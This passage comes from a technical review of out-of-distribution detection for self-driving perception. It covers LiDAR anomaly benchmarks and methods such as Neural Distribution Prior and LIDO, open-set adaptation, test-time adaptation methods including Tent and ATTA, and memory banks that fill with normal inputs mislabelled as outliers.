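4. Calculate how strongly the loss responds to small changes in $h$, the input to the decoder's last layer. The size of this gradient is the OOD score, $S = \lVert \nabla_h L_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$.

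The gradient is essential, since the loss alone gave an AUROC of only 51%. De Vita and colleagues argue that the gradient measures how far the network's internal description would have to change to fit the observed path. A difficult but familiar manoeuvre can also produce a large loss, which may explain why the loss alone performs so poorly.

A detector with an AUROC of 71% is too inaccurate to judge single scenes, but it may be accurate enough to judge a whole drive. If the scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution scenes followed bell curves of equal width, averaging the scores over 20 independent scenes would raise the AUROC to about 99%. Scenes from one drive resemble each other, so reaching that level would take more than 20.

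It is less clear what an operator would do with the answer, since the operator already knows from the vehicle's location that the city is new. A planner needs the detector to flag the scenes in that city where the forecasts will be wrong. The AUROC doesn't measure how well it does this, because every scene from Tel Aviv counts as shifted, even those that were easy to predict.

Whether unfamiliar driving raises or lowers the score may also depend on the training. De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the training set of Argoverse, another driving dataset, and tested whether the score could identify them. The unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what happened on *Shifts*. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after so much data was removed. An alarm triggered by large gradients would have missed those manoeuvres,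 and an operator without known examples of unfamiliar driving could not tell that the score had reversed.

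## LiDAR tests on unknown objects

The LiDAR experiments described earlier moved object detectors and segmentation networks between sensors, but included no unknown objects. Other researchers have tested OOD detectors on unknown objects, in one case with a scanner not used in training.

### Unknown objects in a point cloud

In a LiDAR scan, a crate appears as a small cluster of points, each with a position and an intensity, with an empty patch behind it where the laser could not reach. Doubling the distance leaves about a quarter of the points, so a crate that returns 80 points at 10 m returns 20 at 20 m and 5 at 40 m. Those five points could just as well belong to a bush or a kerb.

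Ordinary points also outnumber unknown ones. In STU, the dataset of Nekrasov and colleagues, 36.9% of the points count as ordinary and 0.03% belong to unknown objects. The scoring ignores the rest. At these proportions, a scan of 100,000 points contains about 30 unknown points, and an FPR95 of 1% means about 370 false alarms.

### Early tests with pasted objects

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of OOD detection for LiDAR object detectors. The researchers inserted objects from a simulator, the Waymo driving dataset and KITTI itself into KITTI scans, rather than using recordings of real hazards. They adjusted the intensities and kept each object at its original distance from the sensor, but did not remove the points behind it.

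Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, objected that inserted objects can be recognised by their missing shadows and remaining differences in intensity. A good result may therefore show only that the method can recognise an insertion. This matters even more when an OOD detector is moved to a new scanner, because one that flags Waymo objects because a different scanner recorded them would do well in the test but might raise false alarms everywhere after the move.

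Kösel and colleagues proposed using rare classes in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, as the unknown objects. These include debris, strollers and animals, all recorded in place by the same 32-beam LiDAR as the rest of the dataset. They removed every training scene that contained one, about 35% of the training data. Their method trains a small network on known objects stretched or squashed to odd proportions. It reached an AP of 24.7%, compared with 13.7% for the maximum softmax probability, although both had an AUROC of about 89%.

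This test is more realistic, but about three quarters of its unknown objects belong to one class, things that people push or pull. It also counts an unknown object only if the object detector has drawn a box there, so hazards the object detector misses entirely do not affect the result.

### Real objects on real roads

STU has 72 sequences, recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras. Two show objects that happened to be on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. For another 68, the team placed chairs, ladders, umbrellas and other objects on quiet roads. The last two contain no anomalies and are used to train and check models on known classes. Of the 70 sequences with anomalies, 19 form a public validation set and 51 form a test set with private labels.

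The scoring covers objects within 50 m that return at least five points. It excludes bins, benches and advertising posts because they appear in the training data without their own class. As with the auto-rickshaws in the Indian camera tests, an OOD detector could flag every bin without penalty. The test sequences come from only six streets, so they provide little evidence about false alarms across a whole city.

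### How much of the difficulty comes from the scanner

The first models tested on STU were trained partly on data from the same vehicle set-up. Nekrasov and colleagues combined SemanticKITTI (German scans from a 64-beam LiDAR), Panoptic-CUDAL (recorded in rural Australia with the same set-up as STU) and one STU sequence without anomalies.

Nekrasov and colleagues also tested how well a network trained on SemanticKITTI alone handles known classes. They measured panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how many objects a network finds with how well it outlines them. On ordinary STU scenes, the network's PQ was 42.8% with SemanticKITTI alone and 52.7% with all three sources. This loss of about ten points is considerable, although they take the result as a sign of a small gap between the datasets. For poles, PQ was 25.9% without the extra data and 59.6% with it.

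Nekrasov and colleagues published no such comparison for unknown objects. Their best OOD detector, a deep ensemble of three separately trained networks, reached an AP of only 5.2% on the test set. On the validation set, its AP fell from 8.5% for points 10 to 20 m away to 0.03% at 40 to 50 m. They attribute the poor results to overconfidence, as with the chair that a network classified as a vehicle. An unfamiliar scanner can't be the main cause, since the networks had trained on data from the scanner used in the tests.

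Nekrasov and colleagues also ran camera-based OOD detectors on images from the vehicle's front camera and scored them at the LiDAR points. RbA and UNO both reached an AP of about 37% on the validation set, far above any of the first LiDAR methods, but their FPR95 was 75% and 62%, respectively. The researchers attribute these errors partly to differences between STU and Cityscapes, including in their labels. For example, the backs of traffic signs are unlabelled in Cityscapes but count as ordinary in STU.

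### Relative Energy Learning

Training on artificial outliers improved these results. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a small branch to the segmentation network. For each point, the branch produces one positive and one negative logit per known class. The OOD score compares the two groups:

$$\Delta E = \log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{negative}} e^{f_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{positive}} e^{f_i}}$$

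This is the log-odds that the point is unknown, so zero means even odds. To learn the negative logits, the network needs examples of unknown objects. A procedure called Point Raise makes them out of road surface:

1. Pick a random road point and take all its neighbours within a radius of 25 to 75 cm.
2. Pull these points towards the sensor, the farthest ones most. A patch stretching from 10 to 11 m away shrinks to between 10 and about 10.5 m.
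3. Raise each point by a random height of 25 to 75 cm.
4. Label the whole cluster as unknown.

The network then learns to separate ordinary points from raised ones. Each raised point counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one because raised points are scarce. Using unlabelled real objects as outliers instead reduced the validation AP from 10.7% to 1.5%.

This score could help after a move because a shift in the logits cancels out if it affects the positive and negative logits equally. In the earlier camera example, lowering every logit by 2 raised the energy score and triggered false alarms. Nobody has checked whether a new scanner shifts the positive and negative logits equally.

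Training only the new branch, with the rest of the network frozen, gave an AP of 4.0% and an FPR95 of 31.6% on the validation set. Fine-tuning the whole network instead raised AP to 10.7% and lowered FPR95 to 9.6%.

### Neural Distribution Prior

Five months later, the same group published a much stronger method. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the imbalance among known classes. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points in SemanticKITTI, while people, bicycles and traffic signs often make up less than 1% each. A network tends to be less reliable on the rare classes, so a single scoring rule for all classes works poorly. The new method multiplies the score by a learned weight $W$:

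$$S = W \cdot \log \frac{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{f_i}}{\sum_{\text{positive}} e^{f_i}} = W \cdot \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta E}\right)$$

To compute $W$, the method compresses the point's logits into 16 numbers and compares them with the "prior", a table of typical patterns that the network learns during training. The resulting weight is at least 1, so it can raise a score but never lower it.

The artificial outliers also differ. Perlin Raise creates them by covering a road patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 m with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics software uses for natural textures. It lifts the 30% of points with the highest noise values by up to 40 cm and labels the largest connected lump as unknown. Neither procedure removes the points that a real object would hide, but this is less serious than in the tests with pasted objects because these outliers are used only for training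 and the test objects are real.

The method also uses real objects without a class, such as bins and lamps, but it asks the network to be only 90% sure that they are unknown. Li and colleagues call this soft outlier exposure. The validation results show how much each part contributes:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.2% | 1.4% |
| Without soft outlier exposure | 67.1% | 1.9% |
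| Without the learned weight | 58.7% | 3.0% |
| Bins and similar objects treated as certain unknowns | 11.0% | 8.3% |

The learned weight explains only part of the improvement over Relative Energy Learning. Without the weight, the formula ranks points exactly as $\Delta E$ does, yet the AP is 58.7%, compared with 10.7% for Relative Energy Learning. Most of the gain must therefore come from the training, including the new outliers.

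### Results on the STU test set

The table compares both methods with two of the first baselines. An object counts as matched if the area it shares with a predicted outline is more than half of their combined area.

| OOD detector | AP | FPR95 | Objects matched | F1 over objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.95% | 81.5% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
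| Relative Energy Learning | 10.2% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 11.6% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 31.3% |

Neural Distribution Prior has six times the AP of Relative Energy Learning but matches fewer objects. Its advantage is far fewer false alarms. The last two columns imply that about 40% of the objects it reports are real, compared with 7% for Relative Energy Learning. A planner could do more with Neural Distribution Prior's output, but three quarters of the hazards still have no matching outline. The method may have flagged some of these but outlined them poorly.

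Newer methods score higher on the validation set. *Counterfactual Occlusion-Aware Learning via Visibility Intervention for LiDAR Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the empty space behind an object as evidence and reaches an AP of 89.0%. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, report an AP of 90.0% and an FPR95 of 0.08%, or about 30 false points per scan. Each scan has about as many unknown points, so these alarms might be usable. Both methods also trained on ordinary STU scans.

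### Would the learned prior survive a move?

A new city changes the mix of classes, for example with less vegetation and more motorcycles. The learned weight should tolerate this fairly well, because it depends on each point's own logits and not on how common a class is in the scan. A new scanner is more likely to cause trouble, because it can change the logits. If every logit drops by the same amount, $\Delta E$ stays the same, but the weight may not, since the method computes it from the raw logits. The prior could therefore lose Relative Energy Learning's tolerance to uniform shifts in the logits.

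A badly fitting prior can be worse than none. Li and colleagues also tried a fixed prior based on class statistics, using a simpler energy score. This prior lowered the AP from 56.9% to 23.9%, even without a move to a new city, sensor or vehicle, while the learned prior raised it to 66.5%.

Neither paper tests moving a detector to a new city, sensor or vehicle. Both methods start from a network trained on SemanticKITTI and Panoptic-CUDAL, then fine-tune it on ordinary STU data before the STU test. The 2026 paper describes its good results on SemanticKITTI as cross-dataset generalisation, but the model was fine-tuned on each dataset separately.

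### From a 64-beam to a 128-beam scanner

Tests that move a model from one LiDAR scanner to another usually leave out unknown objects. For example, in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) test segmentation networks on unseen scanners, but only on known classes.

The exception is *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), which trains an OOD detector called LIDO only on SemanticKITTI, recorded with a 64-beam scanner, and tests it on STU. LIDO learns a typical feature vector for each known class and gives high scores to points whose feature vectors match none of these or are unusually short. It uses no artificial outliers.

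On the STU test set, LIDO reached an AP of 15.0% and an FPR95 of 34.3%. It beat all the first baselines, even though they were trained on data from the target scanner and LIDO was not. It fell far short of Neural Distribution Prior.

Mosco and colleagues did not train a second version of LIDO on STU, so how much performance LIDO loses when moved to STU is unknown. The closest comparison is their test on SemanticKITTI scans with artificial objects inserted on the road. They addressed Kösel and colleagues' objections by removing hidden points, sampling each object along the scanner's beams and calculating realistic intensities.

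| LIDO tested on | mIoU on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, inserted objects | 61.3% | 93.4% | 31.2% |
| STU validation set, real objects | 35.1% | 95.1% | 34.9% |

LIDO labelled known classes much less accurately on the new scanner, but its OOD scores separated unknown from ordinary points about as well as before. UNO showed the reverse pattern on Indian streets, where its OOD scores deteriorated much more than its labelling. The LIDO result is only weak evidence that its scores transfer, because the two tests used different objects and those in STU may be easier to detect. LIDO still performed poorly at longer distances, with an AP of 44.1% at 10 to 20 m, 5.5% at 20 to 30 m and 0.02% at 40 to 50 m. This is a serious problem because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs nearly 30 m to stop, assuming a one-second delay and hard braking.

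Mosco and colleagues write that the cut-off for feature-vector length in LIDO's score also needs adjusting because of the gap between the datasets. On the validation set, a cut-off of 1 gave an AP of 18.9%, while the values they tried from 2 to 5 all gave about 27%. They did not report how many false alarms an alarm threshold set on SemanticKITTI would cause on STU.

Jiang and colleagues provide tentative evidence that training on ordinary scans from the target can improve detection. One of their methods, SRR, starts from LIDO's pretrained network and continues training on 449 ordinary STU scans, without class labels but with artificial outliers. It learns to reconstruct the features of normal points and flags points whose reconstruction errors are unusual. Its validation AP was 85.1%, compared with LIDO's 27.5%. SRR also uses up to four earlier scans, but an intermediate version without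 them still reached 76.1%.

This result is encouraging for a fleet that can collect ordinary recordings but cannot afford to label them, as long as the recordings contain no unknown objects. It does not show how much of the gain came from the STU scans, because the artificial outliers and the new score were added at the same time. Training SRR once on SemanticKITTI alone and once with STU scans added, then testing both versions on STU, would separate these effects without new recordings.

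Such a comparison would still mix the scanner's effect with those of the place and the vehicle. Sanchez and colleagues note that LiDAR datasets have no common sensor set-up, so changing the dataset nearly always changes the sensor too. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) made more scanners available for testing by introducing LidarCODA, which labels real anomalies in scans from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, all recorded with different LiDARs. But Nekrasov and colleagues warn that some objects in the collection behind LidarCODA, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also occur in the training data. A cross-scanner test would have to remove those objects first.

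## Adapting a detector with unlabelled data from the new site

A vehicle records thousands of images on its first day in a new city, and a developer can train on them without paying anyone to label them. However, most adaptation methods assume that every object in the images belongs to a known class, and some of the images may show unknown objects.

### Adapting before the vehicle enters service

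Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. One approach, feature alignment, adds a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish source features from target features, while the main network learns to produce features that the discriminator cannot distinguish. An Indian road then gets much the same features as a German one, as intended. But if 1% of the target pixels show unknown objects and no source pixels do, the two sets of features can match completely only if those pixels also get features typical of a known class. An OOD score based on these features would miss the objects.

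Self-training has a similar problem. The network labels the target images, and the developer trains it further on its high-confidence labels. If it confidently labels a water tank as a truck, the extra training reinforces the mistake. Machine-made labels can also harm the detection of known classes, as in the taxi-to-bus test.

*Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall, 2019) dropped the assumption that the target contains only known classes. *KRADA* (2021) states the same problem for segmentation, where the network has to give every target pixel one of $K$ known labels or the label $K+1$, meaning "unknown".

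The source data has no examples of class $K+1$, the unknown class. A simple remedy is to label a target pixel as unknown during self-training whenever the network's highest class probability falls below a threshold. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. Early in training, the network is also unsure about many ordinary pixels, so walls are labelled as unknown. The network also learns the known classes faster, because their labels are clean while those for the unknown class are noisy, and so it assigns some unknown objects to known classes, in one example labelling a pole as a car.

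Their method, SATS, separates the two tasks:

1. Paint polygons of random shape and colour into the source images, label them as unknown, and train the network on these and the target images.
2. Run this network on the target images and cut out the regions it labels as unknown.
3. Paste those regions into the source images and train a second network. Source and target now share all $K+1$ classes, so ordinary self-training applies.
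4. Add regions that the second network labels as unknown but the first one assigned to a common class, such as road or car.

Ren and colleagues tested SATS on moves from computer-generated streets to Cityscapes. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions. All four versions build on MIC, a self-training method for known classes. BUS is an earlier open-set method.

| Method | Known classes, from GTA5 | Unknown class, from GTA5 | Unknown class, from SYNTHIA |
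|---|---|---|---|
| MIC, with uncertain pixels called unknown after training | 58.2% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| MIC with an extra class | 70.4% | 31.8% | 26.7% |
| BUS | 72.5% | 55.4% | 33.4% |
| SATS | 73.6% | 60.9% | 59.7% |

These are large improvements, but the "unknown" objects were people, riders, trucks, trains, poles and traffic signs. Most of these appear on nearly every street, so step 2 had plenty of examples to cut out, whereas a fleet might record a mattress once in several weeks. The method also depends heavily on its confidence threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the overlap for unknown objects from 60.9% to 28.6%, and a developer without target labels could not have seen the drop.

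Open-set adaptation therefore looks better suited to finding common local objects, such as auto-rickshaws, than rare hazards. Someone could review the regions from step 2 and decide which should have their own class. The adaptation requires substantial training, however, because SATS trains the full network twice.

### Training on unlabelled mixtures

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, which trains the OOD detector on unlabelled recordings. Training maximises the share of unlabelled data that the detector flags, while limiting both the share of normal source images it flags and the classifier's error. If the unlabelled data contain only source-like images and unknown objects, the detector has to flag the unknown objects to increase that share, because it can flag few of the source-like images.

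After a move, the unlabelled data contain hazards and also ordinary things that look different from those at the old site. If 30% of the images show only unfamiliar but ordinary things and 0.1% show a hazard, flagging all the ordinary ones in that 30% counts 300 times as much towards the objective as flagging all the hazards.

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, proposed a correction called SCONE. It uses the energy score with the temperature set to 1, written $E(x)$, and raises an alarm when $E(x) > 0$. WOODS only requires most source images to have an energy below 0. SCONE requires most of them to be below a negative margin $\eta$:

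$$\text{minimise the share of unlabelled images with } E(x) \le 0$$

$$\text{subject to: share of source images with } E(x) \ge \eta \text{ is at most } \alpha$$

The limit on the classifier's error stays in place. If a car in the snow has features close to those of some source car, and the energy changes smoothly with the features, its energy also stays below 0 and the detector doesn't flag it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, SCONE labelled 84.7% of the altered images correctly, compared with 52.8% for WOODS. On handwritten digits, it also detected unknown images slightly better.

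The argument depends on ordinary target inputs being close to source inputs of the same class. The two-world theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable without labels. This one is doubtful for a move to a distant site, because the Cityscapes version of RbA gave ordinary Indian streets high anomaly scores.

The experiments also used far more unknown examples than a vehicle would encounter on the road. In the digit test, they made up 40% of the mixture. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses 10% by default and draws its unknown training and test images from the same collection, so the training data already include the kind of image the network has to detect. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to data that change over time, which fits a fleet better. None of this work shows that the approach can detect hazards when they are as rare as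 they are on real roads.

### Replacing normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes the network while the vehicle drives. Many methods begin with batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each feature value $z$:

$$\hat z = \gamma\, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the network stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset. Smog lowers the contrast of an image, so the stored values no longer fit and later layers receive numbers outside their usual range. Replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the mean and standard deviation of the current image brings the numbers back into range without labels or training.

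But those statistics also depend on what the image shows. A lorry that fills half the view changes them even if the camera and weather stay the same, and correcting for it distorts the features of everything else. Gao and colleagues saw this on Lost and Found, which has the same camera set-up as Cityscapes and therefore little to correct. Replacing the statistics there raised PEBAL's FPR95 from 4.8% to 29.4%.

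### Minimising entropy

Tent, a widely used test-time method, replaces the statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. This can help with a dimly lit car whose probability is split between "car" and "truck". Unfortunately, Tent treats a mattress the same way. If the network gives the mattress a 40% probability of being road and an update raises this to 90%, its softmax score falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

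In *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) measured the gap in entropy between unknown and known inputs. Unknown inputs were easier to detect when the gap was wider, but Tent tends to narrow it. When they moved an action-recognition network from one kitchen to another, Tent raised the average FPR95 from 79.1% to 92.8%.

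Replacing the statistics without minimising entropy is less risky when every image has changed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) used severely corrupted CIFAR images, with corrupted photographs of house numbers as the unknowns. The average AUROC was 69.2% without adaptation, 76.4% with new statistics and 63.6% with Tent. Their method, which lowers the entropy of inputs that seem known and raises it for the rest, reached 94.7%. On a harder collection with a transformer network, it reached 52.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

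### How ATTA works

Gao and colleagues designed ATTA (anomaly-aware test-time adaptation) to avoid both problems on road scenes. It corrects the statistics only as much as each image seems to need, and its entropy loss includes a class for unknown objects. It processes each image in five steps.

**1. Estimate the shift.** In each batch-normalisation layer $l$, ATTA compares the image's mean and standard deviation with the stored ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A sigmoid function turns the sum over all layers into a probability that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain:

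$$P = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\sum_l \text{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_l(x), \sigma_l(x)) \,\|\, \mathcal N(\mu_l, \sigma_l)\big) + a}{b}\right)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the normal variation among training images.

**2. Mix the statistics.** The network then uses

$$\hat\mu_l = P\,\mu_l(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_l, \qquad \hat\sigma_l^2 = P\,\sigma_l^2(x) + (1-P)\,\sigma_l^2.$$

For example, suppose a feature's stored mean and standard deviation are both 1. In a smoggy image the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.5, and $P$ is 0.9, so the mixed mean is 0.46 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.57. A value of 0.9, one standard deviation above the image's own mean, becomes 0.77 after rescaling. With the stored statistics alone it would become −0.1, while the equivalent value in a clear image would become 1. In a familiar image $P$ is low, so the mixed statistics stay close to the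 stored ones.

**3. Turn the scores into probabilities.** ATTA fits two bell curves to the OOD scores of all the pixels in the image, on the assumption that the lower curve represents ordinary pixels and the upper one unknown objects. A pixel with score $S_i$ gets the outlier probability

$$g_i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{S_i - a(x)}{b(x)}\right),$$

where $a(x)$ is the score at which the two weighted curves cross and $b(x)$ is the standard deviation of the image's scores.

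**4. Choose pixels to learn from.** ATTA treats pixels with $g_i$ below 0.3 as ordinary and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest.

**5. Update the network once.** The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i\ \text{ordinary}} \sum_c p_{c,i} \log\big[p_{c,i}(1-g_i)\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\ \text{unknown}} \log g_i.$$

For each image, ATTA lowers a loss that makes the network more confident about the classes of ordinary pixels and raises the outlier probability of unknown ones. The loss weights unknown pixels by $\lambda$, the number of ordinary pixels divided by the number of unknown ones, so 1,000 unknown pixels together count as much as 99,000 ordinary ones. ATTA changes only the network's final classification block and restores the original weights before the next image.

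Step 3 could cause problems on a vehicle. Most road images contain no unknown objects, but the fit still produces an upper curve. The method may then treat some ordinary pixels as unknown, and weight them heavily if there are few of them. Every image in RoadAnomaly shows something unusual, so the results on that collection don't measure this risk.

### What ATTA improved

The table shows PEBAL with each kind of adaptation. The corrupted images are the random mixture of smog, colour shift and blur described earlier.

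| PEBAL with | Corrupted images, AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP | FPR95 | Lost and Found, AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.0% | 97.2% | 45.1% | 44.6% | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| New statistics | 82.0% | 4.3% | 47.8% | 59.4% | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| Tent | 81.4% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 60.0% | 35.3% | 29.5% |
| ATTA | 87.1% | 2.9% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 65.6% | 4.5% |

On the corrupted images, replacing the statistics alone gave most of the benefit. ATTA's lead on these images is also somewhat inflated because Gao and colleagues chose its settings on them, although they tuned Tent's learning rate on them too. They kept ATTA's settings fixed for the other collections, so the results there are better evidence.

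Of the three datasets, RoadAnomaly is the most like a move to a new site, with village and mountain roads, different weather and unusual camera angles. Correcting the statistics selectively, without the last three steps, raised the AP from 45.1% to 55.8%, about three quarters of the total gain. The last three steps alone raised it only to 48.1%. Adding an entropy loss over only the known classes, as in Tent, to the selective correction lowered the AP slightly, to 54.6%. Minimising entropy therefore helped only with a class for unknown objects.

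The largest gain came on RoadObstacle21, where PEBAL's AP rose from 5.0% to 76.5% and its FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 2.8%. This dataset has varied road surfaces, lighting and weather.

Results with simpler scores were mixed. With the energy score, ATTA raised AP on Lost and Found from 16.1% to 17.5%, but it also raised FPR95 from 41.8% to 43.3%. With the maximum logit, it raised FPR95 on the uncorrupted Fishyscapes Static images from 18.3% to 20.9%. These losses are small compared with Tent's, but they show that ATTA can do slight harm where there is little shift to correct.

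Gao and colleagues got an FPR95 of 33.6% on RoadAnomaly when they restored the weights after each image. When they let the changes accumulate, FPR95 was 67.9% with the images in one order and 50.8% in another. But RoadAnomaly's images come from unrelated places. Carrying some information forward might work better on video from a vehicle, where consecutive frames have much more in common.

### Networks without batch normalisation

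Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for every input. ATTA's first two steps do not apply to these models because they store no training statistics to compare or replace. For this reason, *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation* (Janouskova, Shor and colleagues, 2023) excludes methods that depend on batch normalisation from its comparison.

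Gao and colleagues ran the remaining steps on Segmenter, a transformer trained on Cityscapes. With the energy score, its AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 75.6% to 84.8%, and its FPR95 fell from 19.8% to 18.6%. Even before adaptation, and without using stand-in unknown objects, Segmenter did better than PEBAL with ATTA, so on this collection choosing a different network helped more than adapting the old one. Gao and colleagues think layer normalisation already makes a network less sensitive to a change of domain. A transformer may still need some other correction for a new camera, but it is unclear what.

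Newer OOD detectors also score better than PEBAL with ATTA. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 12.9% on RoadAnomaly, only slightly better than the 13.2% of Mask2Anomaly, the network it builds on. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% on Lost and Found. But a detector with good benchmark results can still do badly at a new site, as Mask2Anomaly did on the Indian streets. Adaptation may therefore still improve newer detectors substantially.

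Settings chosen for one kind of shift may not suit another. Janouskova and colleagues compared six methods that adapt a segmentation network to a single image, and found that the best method and the best settings differed between kinds of shift. Their tests had no unknown objects, but the finding may still apply to ATTA, whose settings were chosen using smog, colour shift and blur. A new city may need different settings.

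### Successors on road scenes

Few researchers seem to have developed ATTA's idea further on road scenes. The closest is AEO, the method of Dong and colleagues, which works on LiDAR and camera data together. It scales the entropy of each prediction to lie between 0 and 1, and minimises the loss

$$L = -H \cdot \tanh\big(k(H - h_0)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is an entropy threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the loss changes around it. Inputs well above the threshold become less certain and those well below it more certain, while inputs close to it hardly change. AEO also pushes the LiDAR and camera predictions apart for uncertain inputs and together for confident ones.

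One test moved a segmentation network from the United States data in nuScenes to the Singapore data. The same type of LiDAR recorded both, so the test largely separates the effect of a new city from that of a new sensor type.

| Adaptation | mIoU on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| Tent | 47.9% | 82.8% | 46.8% |
| AEO | 55.0% | 84.6% | 41.1% |

Tent did not worsen FPR95 here, but it lowered mIoU on the known classes by six points. AEO improved all three measures, though by much less than in the kitchens, where it lowered FPR95 from 79.1% to 48.7%.

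The test is also easier than finding debris. Dong and colleagues treated all vehicles as unknown, but vehicles are large, common and present in the training scenes, although they were ignored during training. Another weakness of AEO is that it widens whatever separation the network already has. If the network confidently mistakes a crate for a kerb, the crate falls below the threshold and AEO makes the wrong prediction more confident. If an unfamiliar shopfront is above the threshold, AEO makes the false alarm stronger.

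Recent work also applies test-time adaptation to anomaly segmentation outside driving. Zia, Ali and colleagues (2026) find regions of the score map that persist as the threshold changes and train a small output module on them, in *Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining*. *Learning Topology-Aware Representations via Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar method for detecting defects. Using whole regions might suit road hazards too, since it is less sensitive to speckle than ATTA's pixel-by-pixel choice. However, a patch of unfamiliar pavement can persist across thresholds just as a real hazard, such as a crate, does.

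### The computing cost

Gao and colleagues timed the methods on an older graphics card, the Titan Xp, with images of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels.

| Method | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.2 s | 1.2 GB |
| ATTA | 2.7 s | 3.4 GB |
| Tent | 5.1 s | 12.8 GB |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 17 m in 1.2 seconds and 38 m in 2.7 seconds. Current hardware is much faster, but the ratio between the two times still matters, because a vehicle computer that can process at most 10 images per second would process only four or five with ATTA. *TestMate* (2026) treats limits on memory and computation as part of the problem, but it is about labelling known classes.

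Estimating the shift takes most of the extra time. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating it once and reusing the result when the following images come from the same domain, which cuts the time to 1.5 seconds. Before a fleet enters service in a new city, the developer could perhaps compute new statistics from a few thousand images taken there, then keep them fixed. This would add nothing to the running time and would avoid the noise of single-image statistics. It would also give the developer one fixed network to test, rather than one that changes with every image.

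### Memory banks that poison themselves

Some OOD detectors adapt by updating a store of examples, without changing the network. One type adds the most unusual inputs from each new batch to a store of supposed outliers, and gives an input a higher score if it resembles them. Because it adds a fixed fraction of every batch, it stores normal inputs when a batch has no outliers. Similar normal inputs then score higher, which makes them more likely to be stored from later batches.

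Balachandran modelled this feedback. Let $\rho$ be the share of the outlier store that is really normal, and let $q(\rho)$ be the share of normal inputs among new admissions. The measurements fitted a straight line, $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$. On average, the store stops changing when new admissions have the same composition as the store itself:

$$a + b\rho = \rho \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

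If $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.5, the store settles at 10% normal inputs. The measured values of $a$ and $b$ were about 0.05 and 0.945, which gives 91%. This is consistent with the experiments, where more than 90% of the "outliers" were normal.

The damage was worst under conditions like those on a road, where outliers are rare and arrive in bursts. In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, the AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same OOD detector without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. With 1% outliers, results got worse for all 96 combinations of data and network. Admitting more of each batch increased the average loss, from 0.08 at 5% to 0.37 at 50%. Using a store of supposedly normal inputs lowered the AUROC by only 0.026. As in Balachandran's recalibration tests, none of the data came from driving.

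Balachandran's remedy is an admission gate called WARDEN. It judges new inputs against a fixed reserve of normal examples and never consults the growing store, so earlier mistakes cannot encourage later ones. For each input it computes a conformal p-value from the reserve and converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence that grows as the input becomes more unusual:

$$e = 0.1\, p^{-0.9}$$

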